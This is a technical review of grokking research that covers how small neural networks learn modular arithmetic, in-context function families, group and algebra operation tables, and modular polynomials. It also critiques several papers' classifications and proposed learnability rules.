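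The team found little structure inside the network. They projected the embeddings of the numbers 1 to 100 onto their main directions of variation before and after the jump at 23. The points moved towards the centre but formed no clear groups by parity, prime factors or any other property they tested.

A second experiment used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with the activity from a different input. The team tested ordinary powers, where a^b is smaller than c and no reduction is needed. They report that the attention heads of the final layer were enough to match the full network's accuracy. We can learn little about modular exponentiation from this result, because the network could have memorised the answers. With c at most 100, only 15 pairs of a and b, both at least 2, give a power small enough to qualify.

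In preliminary work by Nguyen, a two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy on a^b modulo 41. This score is higher than that of Africa and colleagues, but the task is much smaller. With one fixed modulus, there are at most 1,681 distinct pairs of a and b if b also runs over the residues, while the earlier network had to handle 100 moduli and far larger inputs. Nguyen gives neither the share of examples used for training nor a training curve, so it is unclear whether generalisation was delayed. Nguyen was still investigating how the network computes the powers.

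### Longer expressions

*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2024) keeps the fixed training set but uses longer questions modulo 97. One task is to add or multiply three or four numbers. Another is to solve small systems of equations, such as finding B from 2 + A = 5 and A + 4 = B.

Networks trained from scratch often failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps. For sums of three numbers, those trained on 10,000 examples (about 1% of the table) averaged 32% test accuracy. New networks that started with the embedding of a network already trained to add two numbers passed 99% after about 29,000 steps. For products of four numbers, training from scratch on about 0.1% of the table gave 67% accuracy, while a network with a transferred embedding passed 99% in 1,737 steps.

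An embedding learned on pairs of numbers therefore helps with longer sums and products, as expected if it encodes the group rather than individual answers. But it also carries information from the two-number table, so these runs don't show that 1% of the longer table is enough by itself. Park and colleagues count any run that passes 99% accuracy as grokked, so their figures measure whether and how quickly runs reach that threshold, not how long after memorisation they do so.

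### Functions inferred from the prompt

A network can also learn a family of operations and infer from examples which one to apply. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) used the 29² = 841 functions z = ax + by modulo 29, one for each pair (a, b). The network never receives a and b, unlike in training on a mixture of known polynomials. It sees up to 32 triples (x, y, z) from one function and has to predict each z.

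The team held back some functions and some inputs (x, y) to test generalisation to each. Six-layer networks trained on few functions generalised at best to new inputs for those functions. They began to solve unseen functions when training covered about 256 of the 841 functions. Larger primes required more training functions. Training stalled unless every batch contained all the training functions equally often, with the same inputs.

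With 256 training functions, the six-layer network's accuracy on unseen functions rose and later fell as training continued, so the team had to stop training early to preserve it. Networks that solved unseen functions also did worse on their training questions, a trade-off that ordinary grokking doesn't involve. The main transition here came from adding functions rather than from training longer.

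He and colleagues propose two methods that the networks use. Suppose the hidden function is 5x + 4y.

- **Ratio matching.** The prompt contains (2, 3) with answer 22, and the query is (4, 6). Both inputs have doubled, so the answer also doubles, to 44, which is 15 modulo 29.
- **Modular regression.** The prompt also contains (1, 1) with answer 9, and the query is (3, 4). Adding the two examples gives the query, so the answer is 22 + 9 = 31, which is 2 modulo 29.

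Ratio matching works only if at least one example is a multiple of the query, while regression can combine several examples. With few examples, the two-layer and four-layer networks both succeeded mainly on queries that ratio matching can solve. With about ten, the four-layer network also solved queries that require combining examples, but the two-layer network mostly failed on them.

In the two-layer network, one first-layer head attends mostly within a single triple. Its outputs arrange the non-zero pairs (x, y) in a circle of circles, each with 28 positions ordered by discrete logarithm. This layout suits multiplication and division. A second-layer head attends to earlier examples, and the arrangement of its outputs changes with the function, so it appears to carry information about a and b.

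The evidence for regression is weaker. The team found that the final layer of the four-layer network produces similar vectors for inputs with the same answer, but no clear sign of how its MLPs perform the addition. They also did not determine whether the heads without circular patterns matter.

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) followed up on the same task, using four seeds and between 32 and 512 training functions. Networks trained on 256 or more functions solved unseen functions on familiar inputs. When the inputs were also new, networks succeeded only with the highest function counts and a suitable share of the inputs in training. Qchohi and Rossi also sampled slightly different versions of each network's weights and measured how much the resulting predictions disagreed. The disagreement fell sharply around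 the transition to generalisation, so it could help detect generalisation without knowing the right answers.

### Number sequences

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, studied a related task in which each number x is followed by ax + c modulo m, as in simple random-number generators. With the modulus fixed at 2048, a transformer with one layer and one head learned to continue sequences with unseen values of a and c. When the modulus was also new, the networks needed at least three layers.

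The method relies on binary digits. With m = 8, a = 5 and c = 3, the sequence starting at 0 is 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1 and then repeats. The last binary digit repeats every two steps and the last two digits every four. A network can therefore look back four steps and copy the last two digits. For modulus 2048, accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, where the network can first look back twice as far as before. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses binary digits, although its input represents each number as a single symbol.

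The networks first learned sequences that repeat within the prompt, which they could solve by copying, and only later learned those with longer periods. They therefore learned the rule late, but accuracy on unseen parameters rose at the same time as accuracy on the longer-period training sequences.

*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) extended the work to generators that also scramble and truncate their output. The number of examples needed in the prompt grew as the square root of the modulus. For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, even with datasets of up to five billion symbols, training stalled for so long that the networks learned only when the data included smaller moduli.

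### Symbols without fixed meanings

In all these tasks, a symbol keeps its meaning, so the embedding can store facts about it. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *In-Context Algebra* by randomly reassigning 16 symbols to group elements in every sequence. A four-layer transformer read up to 200 equations from one or more small groups and had to complete the next equation.

The model reached near-perfect accuracy even when neither the equation nor its mirror image had appeared in the sequence. It did equally well on groups of eight elements excluded from training. Accuracy was lower on quasigroups, whose tables contain every element once in each row and column but whose operations need not be associative, and it fell sharply on arbitrary tables.

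Todd and colleagues found no waves in this network. It relied on methods closer to solving a Sudoku:

- **Copying.** One head finds an earlier copy of the equation, or failing that its mirror image, and copies the answer. Transplanting this head's activity into a sequence without a copy raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08.
- **Identity.** One head favours both symbols in the question as answers, and another suppresses whichever symbol earlier equations showed to be the identity.
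- **Elimination.** In a group, an element appears only once in each row and column. If K∘B = T, then K∘Q cannot be T. The network narrows the answer to symbols from the same group and rules out those already used. When the team transplanted the part of the activity that carries the set of candidates, the answer changed as predicted in 99.8% of cases.

Moving brackets, which gave 2 + 2 = 4 in the half-empty table modulo 5, was the network's weakest method, with about 60% accuracy on questions designed to require it. During training, copying appeared abruptly, identity recognition and elimination then improved more gradually, and moving brackets appeared last. Because every training sequence assigned the symbols anew, these stages show the order in which the network acquired its methods, not a delay between memorising a table and completing it.

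## Controlled comparisons: how commutativity, associativity and identity elements affect learning

Every group is associative and has an identity element and inverses, so training on groups can't show which of these properties makes an operation easier to learn. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026) tried to separate these properties in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* by training networks on operations that all have the same 49 elements but differ in whether they are commutative, associative or unital (having an identity element).

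### Eight numbers that determine a table

Their operations are multiplications in finite-dimensional algebras. An algebra is a set whose elements one can add, scale and multiply, where multiplication distributes over addition, so that (u + v)·w = u·w + v·w. The complex numbers are an algebra of dimension 2, because every complex number a + bi is a combination of two basis elements, 1 and i.

In the complex numbers modulo 7, a and b are residues. This gives 49 elements and an operation table with 2,401 entries. The rule i² = −1 becomes i² = 6. For example:

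(2 + 3i)(4 + 5i) = 8 + 10i + 12i + 15i² = −7 + 22i

Modulo 7, −7 is 0 and 22 is 1, so the answer is i.

The calculation only uses the products of the basis elements, since the distributive law takes care of the rest. There are four such products, each with two coordinates:

| Product | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of i |
|---|---|---|
| 1·1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1·i | 0 | 1 |
| i·1 | 0 | 1 |
| i·i | 6 | 0 |

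These eight numbers are the structure tensor, C. The entry C_jkl is the coefficient of basis element l in the product of basis elements j and k. The product of any two elements u and v then has the coordinates

(u·v)_l = Σ C_jkl u_j v_k (summed over j and k, modulo 7).

Changing the numbers changes the operation. For example, replacing the 6 with 0 gives the dual numbers, in which i² = 0. Every choice of eight residues defines an algebra, so there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 possible tensors. Properties of the operation can be written as equations in C. For instance, the product is commutative exactly when C_jkl = C_kjl for all j, k and l.

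Groups fit the same framework if each group element becomes a basis element and C_jkl is 1 when j∘k = l and 0 otherwise. But for a group with n elements, the tensor has n³ entries and contains the same information as the operation table. In the 49-element algebras, the tensor's eight entries determine all 2,401 answers, so even the algebras that are neither associative nor commutative have much more structure than an arbitrary table. Someone who knew each element's coordinates could work out the whole tensor from four well-chosen products.

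As before, the network receives an arbitrary symbol for each element, not its coordinates. Notsawo and colleagues contrast this with algebras over the real numbers, where a model can work directly with the coordinates. Learning the product then amounts to solving linear equations, and delayed generalisation typically occurs only if researchers induce it, for example with very large starting weights.

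### Which algebras were easiest to learn

Notsawo and colleagues grouped all the tensors by their three properties and drew ten from each group. They trained on 20% to 90% of each table, in steps of ten percentage points, with two runs per combination. Most of the published results come from MLPs, and some come from transformers.

| Associative | Commutative | Identity | Tensors reported | Ease of learning |
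|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 1,741 | easiest |
| yes | no | no | 96 | second easiest |
| yes | yes | yes | 996 | harder |
| no | yes | no | 114,912 | harder |
| no | no | no | 5,647,056 | harder |

The other three combinations don't occur in dimension 2. The three harder classes behaved almost identically. As with groups, networks trained on a small share of the table only memorised it. With a larger share they generalised after a delay, which shortened as the share grew further.

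Associativity is evidently not necessary for grokking. The experiments don't show that it helps by itself either, since algebras like the complex numbers were about as hard to learn as those with none of the three properties. Commutativity also made no visible difference among the non-associative algebras. Symmetric operations did have an advantage in the survey by Power and colleagues, but these MLPs have separate weights for the left and right inputs, so they can't ignore position as a transformer can.

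Surprisingly, an identity element seems to make learning slower. Notsawo and colleagues explain this with representations, which work for algebras much as they do for groups. If an algebra has an identity element, its representations must map that element to the identity matrix. They argue that this condition eliminates many solutions that a network could otherwise find.

It is unclear why this condition would constrain a network. Training rewards correct answers, whether or not the network's features meet the formal definition of a representation. One of the additional solutions mentioned assigns the zero matrix to every element, so it can't help a network distinguish answers.

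### Recounting the algebras with an identity

There is also a problem with the number of unital algebras. The following count is not in the paper, but readers can check it by hand.

In an algebra of dimension 2 over the residues modulo 7, an identity e can be any of the 48 non-zero elements. Any element f that is not a multiple of e forms a basis with it. The identity fixes the products e·e = e and e·f = f·e = f, so only f·f is free, and it can be any of the 49 elements. This gives 48 · 49 = 2,352 unital tensors, all commutative and associative, whereas the paper reports 996.

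The total for the two associative and commutative classes is right. The paper's figures add up to 996 + 1,741 = 2,737, which leaves 385 tensors without an identity if 2,352 have one. A separate count of the non-unital tensors gives the same number. If we write elements as pairs of residues, there are only three possible tables, up to renaming the elements:

- Every product is zero (1 tensor).
- (a, b)·(c, d) = (ac, 0) (336 tensors).
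- (a, b)·(c, d) = (0, ac) (48 tensors).

It therefore looks as if Notsawo and colleagues counted 1,356 unital tensors as non-unital.

A likely cause is that they solved the equations for the identity partly in ordinary arithmetic instead of modulo 7. For example, if the basis elements of the complex numbers are 1 + i and i, the identity is x(1 + i) + yi, where 6y = 1, x + y = 0 and 2x + y = 1. Modulo 7, x = 1 and y = 6 satisfy all three equations. In ordinary arithmetic, the first two give y = 1/6 and x = −1/6, which contradicts the third, so the complex numbers would appear to have no identity.

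By a hand count, 996 of the 2,352 unital tensors have identity equations that can also be solved in ordinary fractions. This matches the published figure, so the tensors were very likely sorted by solving the equations in fractions, although only the code used for the sorting could confirm this. According to the paper's appendix, the equations must be solved modulo p.

If the ten "non-unital" commutative tensors were drawn at random from the list of 1,741, about eight of them would have had an identity. The experiment would then have compared mostly unital algebras with other unital algebras, and the difference in speed would be almost no evidence of how identity elements affect learning.

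### Fewer distinct questions

The ten tensors may still have been non-unital, for example if the error affected only the published counts. In that case, the comparison has another problem, because algebras without an identity have much simpler tables.

In the table (a, b)·(c, d) = (ac, 0), the answer depends only on a and c, and at most seven of the 49 elements occur as answers. The 2,401 entries contain only 49 distinct pairs (a, c), so a training set with 20% of the table contains each pair about ten times on average. Once the network has learned which symbols are interchangeable, it has little left to predict. The same is true of (0, ac), and the zero product is even simpler.

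None of this can happen in an algebra with an identity e. Multiplying by e leaves every element unchanged, so all 49 elements occur as answers and no two rows of the table are the same. Among the associative and commutative algebras of dimension 2, having an identity and having a richer table always go together.

The non-commutative associative class has a similar shortcut. Up to renaming, its 96 tensors give only the table (a, b)·(c, d) = (ac, ad) and its mirror image. The product depends on the left input only through a, so the table has seven distinct rows and 7 · 49 = 343 distinct questions. The unital algebras have 1,225 distinct questions, counting u·v and v·u as one.

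The reported order of difficulty follows the number of distinct questions, which is 49 in the easiest class, 343 in the next, and higher in the unital class. Repetition could therefore explain why both easy classes were easier, even if the identity had no effect. This order would be harder to explain if most of the sample had been misclassified, because a group with eight unital algebras out of ten should have been harder than the non-commutative class. But neither possibility supports the conclusion that an identity slows learning. Testing that would require comparing unital and non-unital algebras with equally varied rows and answers.

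### Rank, sparsity and renaming

Notsawo and colleagues also compared tensors by rank. They arrange each tensor's eight numbers in a matrix with one row for each coordinate of the answer, and the rank is the number of independent rows. At rank 2, the answers span the whole plane of 49 elements, while at rank 1 they all lie on one line because one coordinate of the answer is a fixed multiple of the other. Networks took longer to generalise on tensors of rank 2 and ended with a higher test loss.

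The finding about rank is more secure than the one about identities because it doesn't depend on the doubtful classification. An algebra's rank also doesn't change with the basis. But the comparison covers only ranks 1 and 2, so it doesn't show how learning time grows with rank in larger algebras. In practice, it shows that operations with at most seven possible answers are easier to learn than those with up to 49.

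They also varied sparsity. Their figures label it with values up to 8 and show slower learning at higher values, but the paper concludes that sparsity often speeds up generalisation. These are consistent if the label counts non-zero entries, which would mean that networks learned faster when more of the eight numbers were zero.

Unlike rank, the number of zeros depends on the choice of basis. The complex numbers modulo 7 have four non-zero entries with the basis 1 and i, but seven with the basis 1 + i and i. Changing the basis only renames the arbitrary symbols that the network receives. This contradicts the argument by Notsawo and colleagues that the choice of basis matters because the network receives raw coordinates.

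The apparent effect of sparsity must therefore come from something that varies with it, possibly rank. If only one of the eight numbers is non-zero, the answer depends on one coordinate of each input and lies on a line, so the table again has 49 distinct questions.

The same caution applies to an experiment in which they changed single entries of the complex numbers' tensor. They report that one change can dramatically shorten or lengthen the delay, which averaged about 6,700 steps according to the conference poster by Notsawo and colleagues. Some of these changes create a different operation, such as i² = 0, but replacing i² = −1 with i² = 3 gives the same table under new names, because (2i)² = −4, which is 3 modulo 7. Any difference in delay between those two can come only from the random choice of starting weights and training entries.

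### Algebra-like features inside the network

The team also looked for algebraic structure in the networks' internal activity while training them on the complex numbers modulo 7. They used a probe, a simple model fitted to a network's features to find out what information they contain.

1. For each element, they record one feature vector for its use as a left input, one for its use as a right input, and one for its role as an answer, taken from the unembedding layer.
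2. They fit a single bilinear map, which works like a structure tensor but acts on these vectors. It has to turn the left vector of u and the right vector of v into the answer vector of u·v, for all pairs.
3. The score is the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual answer vectors, which is 1 when they all point in the same direction.

The score stayed relatively low while the network was memorising and rose sharply when it generalised. When training data were scarce, networks with higher scores had higher test accuracy.

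A high score alone would mean little, because a bilinear map with enough dimensions can reproduce any table, even a random one. The change in score during training is more informative, because it shows that the features became easier to combine by one common rule. The probe doesn't identify that rule or show that the network uses it. In the transformer, the embedding layer's score hardly changed as the network generalised. Notsawo and colleagues suspect this is because the network used the same vectors to read inputs and score answers, and they leave open whether the embedding develops some other structure.

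A rise that coincides with generalisation also doesn't show which caused which. In the preprint *Structure-Specific Representational Priors*, Howe (2026) makes the stronger, causal claim that the grokking delay is the time a network needs to form the right features. The probe results are compatible with this claim, but testing it requires changing the features and measuring the effect on the delay.

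### Non-commutative groups and small tables

Every associative algebra of dimension 2 with an identity is commutative, so the main experiments could not include a noncommutative algebra with both of these properties. Notsawo and colleagues therefore added two larger examples, the 2-by-2 matrices modulo 3 and the upper triangular 2-by-2 matrices modulo 5 (those with a zero below the diagonal). Networks generalised on both after a delay.

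*Grokking Beyond Addition*, a 2026 study deposited on the research repository Zenodo without peer review, comes to a much more pessimistic conclusion about non-commutative operations. It reports on one-layer transformers, with vectors of 64 numbers, trained on eight operations. The commutative operations, which come from groups and a ring with a composite modulus, all reached 100% test accuracy. The networks failed to generalise on four non-commutative groups, although they fitted the training entries perfectly:

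- S3, the permutations of three objects
- D5, the rotations and reflections of a regular pentagon
- A4, the even permutations of four objects
- S4, all permutations of four objects

The study attributes the failures to limited capacity. A commutative group's irreducible representations are all single numbers (if complex numbers are allowed), while a non-commutative group also has some that need larger matrices. According to the study, a network of width 64 is too small to handle those matrices.

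A lack of room to store the representations can't explain these failures for the smaller groups. S3 has two irreducible representations of dimension 1 and one of dimension 2, so their matrices have 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 entries in total for each group element. In general, this total equals the number of elements in the group. Even for S4, it is only 24, well below the 64 numbers available. The MLP might still be too small to multiply the matrices, and the question of a capacity threshold comes up again with operations without inverses.

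The size of the tables offers another explanation. The non-commutative groups in this study are tiny compared with the non-commutative operations on which other networks generalised:

| Operation | Elements | Table entries | Training entries per row at a 50% share | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 36 | 3 | no |
| D5 | 10 | 100 | 5 | no |
| A4 | 12 | 144 | 6 | no |
| S4 | 24 | 576 | 12 | no |
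| 2-by-2 matrices modulo 3 | 81 | 6,561 | about 40 | yes |
| S5 | 120 | 14,400 | 60 | yes |
| Upper triangular matrices modulo 5 | 125 | 15,625 | about 62 | yes |

The 50% share is only for comparison, since the studies used different shares. At any fixed share, the number of training equations that contain a given element grows with the size of the group. Half of S3's table is only 18 equations, which gives a network very little evidence about each symbol.

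Power and colleagues trained networks that generalised on S5, which shows that neither non-commutativity nor large representations prevent generalisation on their own. S5 has irreducible representations with dimensions up to 6, compared with 3 for S4. But these networks were also deeper and twice as wide, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of table size.

Small tables don't always lead to failure. Ootani's language model could learn addition modulo 10, whose table is the same size as D5's, but it trained on 80% of the table and started from pretrained weights. Addition may also need less data than D5 because it is commutative. Scarce data and non-commutativity could therefore have caused the failures together.

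Non-commutative groups may also require more computation. One measure is the smallest number of multiplications needed to compute a product in the algebra built from the group, which is another kind of tensor rank. For a commutative group with 24 elements, this number is 24, one for each representation. For S4, which also has 24 elements, *Differentiable Algebra Discovery Accelerates Grokking via a Non-Fourier Mechanism* gives an upper bound of 55, compared with 64 for ordinary matrix multiplication. The bound doesn't predict training time, but it illustrates that commutative and non-commutative groups of the same size differ in more than whether the order of the inputs matters.

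*Grokking Beyond Addition* also found partial traces of the groups' representations in the networks that failed. These networks may have begun to learn the operation but lacked the data or training time to finish. The study reports that the embeddings for all eight operations were similar to one another, scoring at least 0.80 on a standard similarity measure. Pairs in which only one network generalised also scored this high, so the measure can't explain the difference in outcome.

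A direct test would train the same network on commutative groups of matching size (addition modulo 6, 10, 12 and 24), using the same share of each table for training. If the networks also failed on those, the tables would be too small. If they succeeded, non-commutativity would be a much more plausible cause. Training the same one-layer network of width 64 on S5 would show whether more data is enough to overcome non-commutativity. Until someone runs these comparisons, scarce data is the more likely main cause of failure, since networks have generalised on non-commutative operations with larger tables.

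## Constructed weights and a proposed rule for which polynomials can be learned

Researchers can also first calculate weights that carry out an operation and then check whether training finds them. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) does this for addition, using a network simple enough to follow by hand. The construction led to a proposed rule for which polynomials networks can learn.

### Adding with waves

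Gromov's network is an MLP with one hidden layer. It receives a and b each as a list of p numbers, with a 1 in the position of the residue and 0 elsewhere. Each neuron therefore adds one weight for a and one for b, then squares the sum instead of applying ReLU. The logit of each candidate answer c is a weighted sum of these squares.

Every neuron has a frequency k and three phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, which shift its waves along the circle of residues. Its weights are the cosines of three angles:

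- for the first input, A = 2πka/p + φ₁
- for the second input, B = 2πkb/p + φ₂
- for the candidate answer, C = 2πkc/p + φ₃

The calculation then has four steps.

1. **Squaring.** The neuron outputs (cos A + cos B)² = cos²A + cos²B + 2 cos A cos B. Only the last term, the cross term, mixes the two inputs. It equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), and the angle A + B contains the sum a + b.
2. **Comparing with a candidate.** Multiplying cos(A + B) by the output weight cos C gives ½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C). Written out, the first half is ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).
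3. **Matching the phases.** If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases drop out of this term. It is then largest when c is the right answer, whatever the values of φ₁ and φ₂.
4. **Cancelling the rest.** Every other term keeps some combination of φ₁ and φ₂. One of them, for example, is ½ cos(A − B + C), which has the phase 2φ₁. Across many neurons with different phases, these terms are positive in some and negative in others, so they largely cancel. The wanted term has the same value in every neuron of a given frequency, so it adds up.

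To see this with numbers, take 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. A neuron with frequency 1 and all phases at zero computes cos 216° + cos 288° = −0.81 + 0.31 = −0.5, and its square is 0.25. On its own it favours the answer 0, as it would for almost any inputs. Now use nine neurons, one for each way of choosing φ₁ and φ₂ from 0°, 120° and 240°. With these evenly spaced phases, the unwanted terms cancel exactly:

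| Logit for candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, frequency 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Nine neurons, frequency 1 | −3.64 | 1.39 | 4.50 | 1.39 | −3.64 |
| Nine neurons, frequency 2 | 1.39 | −3.64 | 4.50 | −3.64 | 1.39 |
| All eighteen neurons | −2.25 | −2.25 | 9.00 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score. For p = 97, however, the answers on either side of it would score 99.8% as high, so a small error could change the prediction. Combining all the frequencies gives every wrong answer the same low score.

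Gromov draws the phases at random, so the cancellation is approximate and improves as the network gets wider. Trained networks reach perfect accuracy with fewer neurons because training can adjust the phases to improve the cancellation.

Training finds weights of this kind. Gromov trained the network on 49% of the table with plain gradient descent and no regularisation. The network memorised first and generalised later. Its weights were close to cosine waves, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero.

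The same weights also work with ReLU, although the network needs more neurons. Gromov had only numerical evidence for this, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. Informally, this works because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 terms cancel, and |x| rises on both sides of zero, much as x² does.

### From addition to any polynomial

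The derivation still works if the weights use f(a) and g(b) in place of a and b, and the network then computes f(a) + g(b). For x² + y², the first weight becomes cos(2πkx²/p + φ₁).

The weights can also be adapted to compute F(a + b) by having the output weight for each answer c use the residue that F maps to c. If F is invertible, there is only one such residue. For (a + b)², most squares have two roots, and Gromov's formula uses only one of them, so it is right about half the time.

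Giving each answer the sum of the waves for all its roots fixes this. Modulo 5, 2 and 3 both square to 4, so the logit for 4 is the sum of the logits for 2 and 3 in the table above, 9.00 − 2.25 = 6.75. The logit for 1 is −4.50, the logit for 0 is −2.25, and the answers 2 and 3 have no roots, so their logits are 0. The logit for 4 is the largest, so the network correctly answers that (3 + 4)² is 4. Gromov's plots of a trained network show activity for both roots, which fits this solution.

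Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but a University of Maryland group supplied one in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024). It replaces the non-zero inputs and answers with their discrete logarithms and uses waves that repeat every p − 1 steps, while a separate neuron handles zero. The group also trained an MLP on half of the multiplication table modulo 97. After it grokked, its weights were also periodic when the residues were ordered by their logarithms.

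They also extended the addition network to sums of S numbers by raising each neuron's total to the power S instead of squaring it. For three numbers, expanding (cos A + cos B + cos D)³ gives a term with the product cos A cos B cos D, which contains the wave needed for the sum, cos(A + B + D). The number of unwanted terms grows exponentially with S, and so does the width needed to cancel them.

With both parts available, they could build a network for a whole polynomial:

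1. A separate multiplication network computes each term, such as x⁴y.
2. A softmax sharpens each result until almost all its weight is on one residue.
3. An addition network multiplies the results by their coefficients and adds them up.

The networks with constructed weights got every table entry right for three polynomials, including 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³, modulo both 23 and 97. According to the paper, neither MLPs nor transformers learn these polynomials through training.

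### Why the existence of weights is not enough

All six networks had calculated weights, so their success shows what a network can represent, not what it can learn. *Learning words in groups* (2025) credits Gromov and others with showing that extra layers let networks learn general polynomials. This overstates the result if it refers to the Maryland constructions.

Weights that reproduce a finite table always exist, even if the answers are random, because a wide enough network can use one neuron for each entry. Training on part of the table doesn't single out the right weights, because many settings fit the training entries but give different answers for the rest. Which setting the network learns depends on its starting weights, the optimiser and pressures such as weight decay.

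The polynomial x³ + xy² + y, on which Power and colleagues' networks failed, illustrates this. Only one of its terms, xy², contains both variables, and a multiplication network can compute it. The other two terms each depend on one input, so the network can look them up. A network built this way would complete the whole table.

Some unusual networks do fail because no suitable weights exist. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) analyses a network that takes complex numbers as inputs and always outputs a combination of the same few terms. If the target needs any other term, the loss on the training data can't fall below a certain level, however wide the network is. The failures on polynomials look different, because those networks fit their training entries perfectly.

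### The proposed rule

The Maryland group's rule concerns two-layer MLPs trained on a polynomial in two variables modulo a prime, with common optimisers, loss functions and forms of regularisation. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* states that such a network "achieves 100% test accuracy if the modular polynomial is of the following form":

h(g₁(n₁) + g₂(n₂)) mod p

Here n₁ and n₂ are the inputs, and g₁, g₂ and h are any functions on the residues modulo p. The group calls this claim "weak generalization". Their "strong" version is the same claim about standard networks in general, including transformers, provided they start untrained.

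Both versions use "if" rather than "only if", so taken literally, they predict success for polynomials of this form and make no prediction for the others. But the group presents the rule as separating learnable from non-learnable polynomials, and counts failures outside the form as evidence for it. Neither version specifies the share of the data used for training, although the outcome depends on it.

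To test the rule, they trained MLPs on half of the table for three polynomials of this form, and then on the same polynomials with a small term added or subtracted. Every network fitted its training entries perfectly. The test accuracies were:

| Polynomial of the required form | Test accuracy, modulo 97 and 23 | Altered by | Modulo 97 | Modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | + xy | 2.27% | 1.89% |
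| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | − x² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | − y | 72.32% | 2.64% |

Training succeeded on (2x + 3y)⁴ and (5x³ + 2y⁴)² even though h is not invertible in either. The networks scored close to chance on five of the six altered polynomials.

### Four polynomials from the original survey

The polynomial x² + y² clearly has this form, because g₁ and g₂ can square their inputs and h can leave the sum unchanged. To show that some polynomials don't, suppose that a polynomial has the form and that no two columns of its table are alike. Then g₂ must have a different value for every y, so it takes all p values. Adding g₁(x) modulo p only reorders these values, so every row contains the same answers, though possibly in a different order. A polynomial with distinct columns therefore can't have the form if its rows don't all contain the same answers.

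- **x² + xy + y².** Modulo 97, the row for x = 0 contains the squares, while the row for x = 1 contains the squares shifted by 25, since y² + y + 1 = (y + 49)² + 25. These are different sets, because a set that stayed the same under this shift would have to contain every residue.
- **x³ + xy.** The row for x = 0 contains only zeros, while the row for x = 1 contains every residue once.
- **x³ + xy² + y.** The row for x = 0 contains every residue once, while the row for x = 1 has only 49 different answers.

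But ordinary multiplication also fails this test, because its row for x = 0 contains only zeros and its row for x = 1 contains every residue. The Maryland group counts multiplication as having the form, with discrete logarithms as g₁ and g₂, but these logarithms add modulo p − 1, not modulo p, and zero has no discrete logarithm. To cover multiplication, the rule must also allow h(g₁(x)·g₂(y)).

The three polynomials above don't fit this wider reading. If all columns differ, g₂ again takes every value, including zero, and the answer must be the same throughout the column where g₂ is zero, but none of the three has such a column.

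These verdicts can be compared with Gromov's MLPs and with the one-layer transformers in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, all trained modulo 97:

| Polynomial | Has the form | MLPs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | yes | 100% | generalised from a 30% share |
| x² + xy + y² | no | about 97% at a 73% share | 34% at a 30% share, generalised from 80% |
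| x³ + xy | no | not reported | 5% at a 30% share, generalised only at 90% |
| x³ + xy² + y | no | at most 1% | 4% at a 30% share, 18% at 90% |

The rule correctly predicts the order of difficulty, since the one polynomial with the required form is by far the easiest to learn. But only x³ + xy² + y fails at every share of training data, as it did in the original survey.

### When repeated answers look like learning

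Repetition within the table may explain some of the successes outside the form. The following calculations are not in the papers, but they account for several odd results.

The altered polynomial with 72.32% test accuracy is (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y. It depends on x only through x³. Modulo 97, each non-zero cube has three cube roots, so the table consists mostly of groups of three identical rows. If the training set contains half of the table, it includes at least one of the two copies of a held-out entry 75% of the time. A network that memorised its training entries and learned which rows are interchangeable would therefore score about 75%. Modulo 23, every residue has exactly one cube root, so no rows are identical, and accuracy was 2.64%.

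Repetition may also explain why the choice of prime mattered for x³ + xy. When trained on 90% of the table, transformers generalised modulo 97 but not modulo 59 or 113, which surprised the team. Modulo 97, multiplying x by 35 and y by 61 doesn't change the answer, because 35³ = 1 and 35·61 = 1. Nearly every entry therefore has two copies elsewhere in the table, and with 90% of the table used for training, at least one copy is in the training set 99% of the time. No such multiplication exists modulo 59 or 113. The explanation is incomplete, because with 80% of the table used for training, 96% of the held-out entries had a copy in the training set but accuracy was only 16%. Training modulo other primes that have such multiplications, such as 61, 67, 103 and 109, would test the explanation.

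For x² + xy + y², the copies are mirror images, because swapping x and y doesn't change the result. When the transformers were trained on 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the table, their test accuracy was 34%, 47%, 56%, 65% and 74%. That is only slightly higher than the share of held-out entries whose mirror image was in training, which is about the same as the training share. The networks may have done little more than memorise the table and ignore the order of the inputs.

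A comparison with x² + xy + y² + x supports this. Modulo 97 it equals (x + 33)² + (x + 33)(y + 32) + (y + 32)² + 32, so its table is the table for x² + xy + y² with the rows, columns and answers renamed. But the two inputs are renamed differently, so swapping x and y can now change the answer. At a 70% share, adding the x term lowered accuracy from 74% to 17%.

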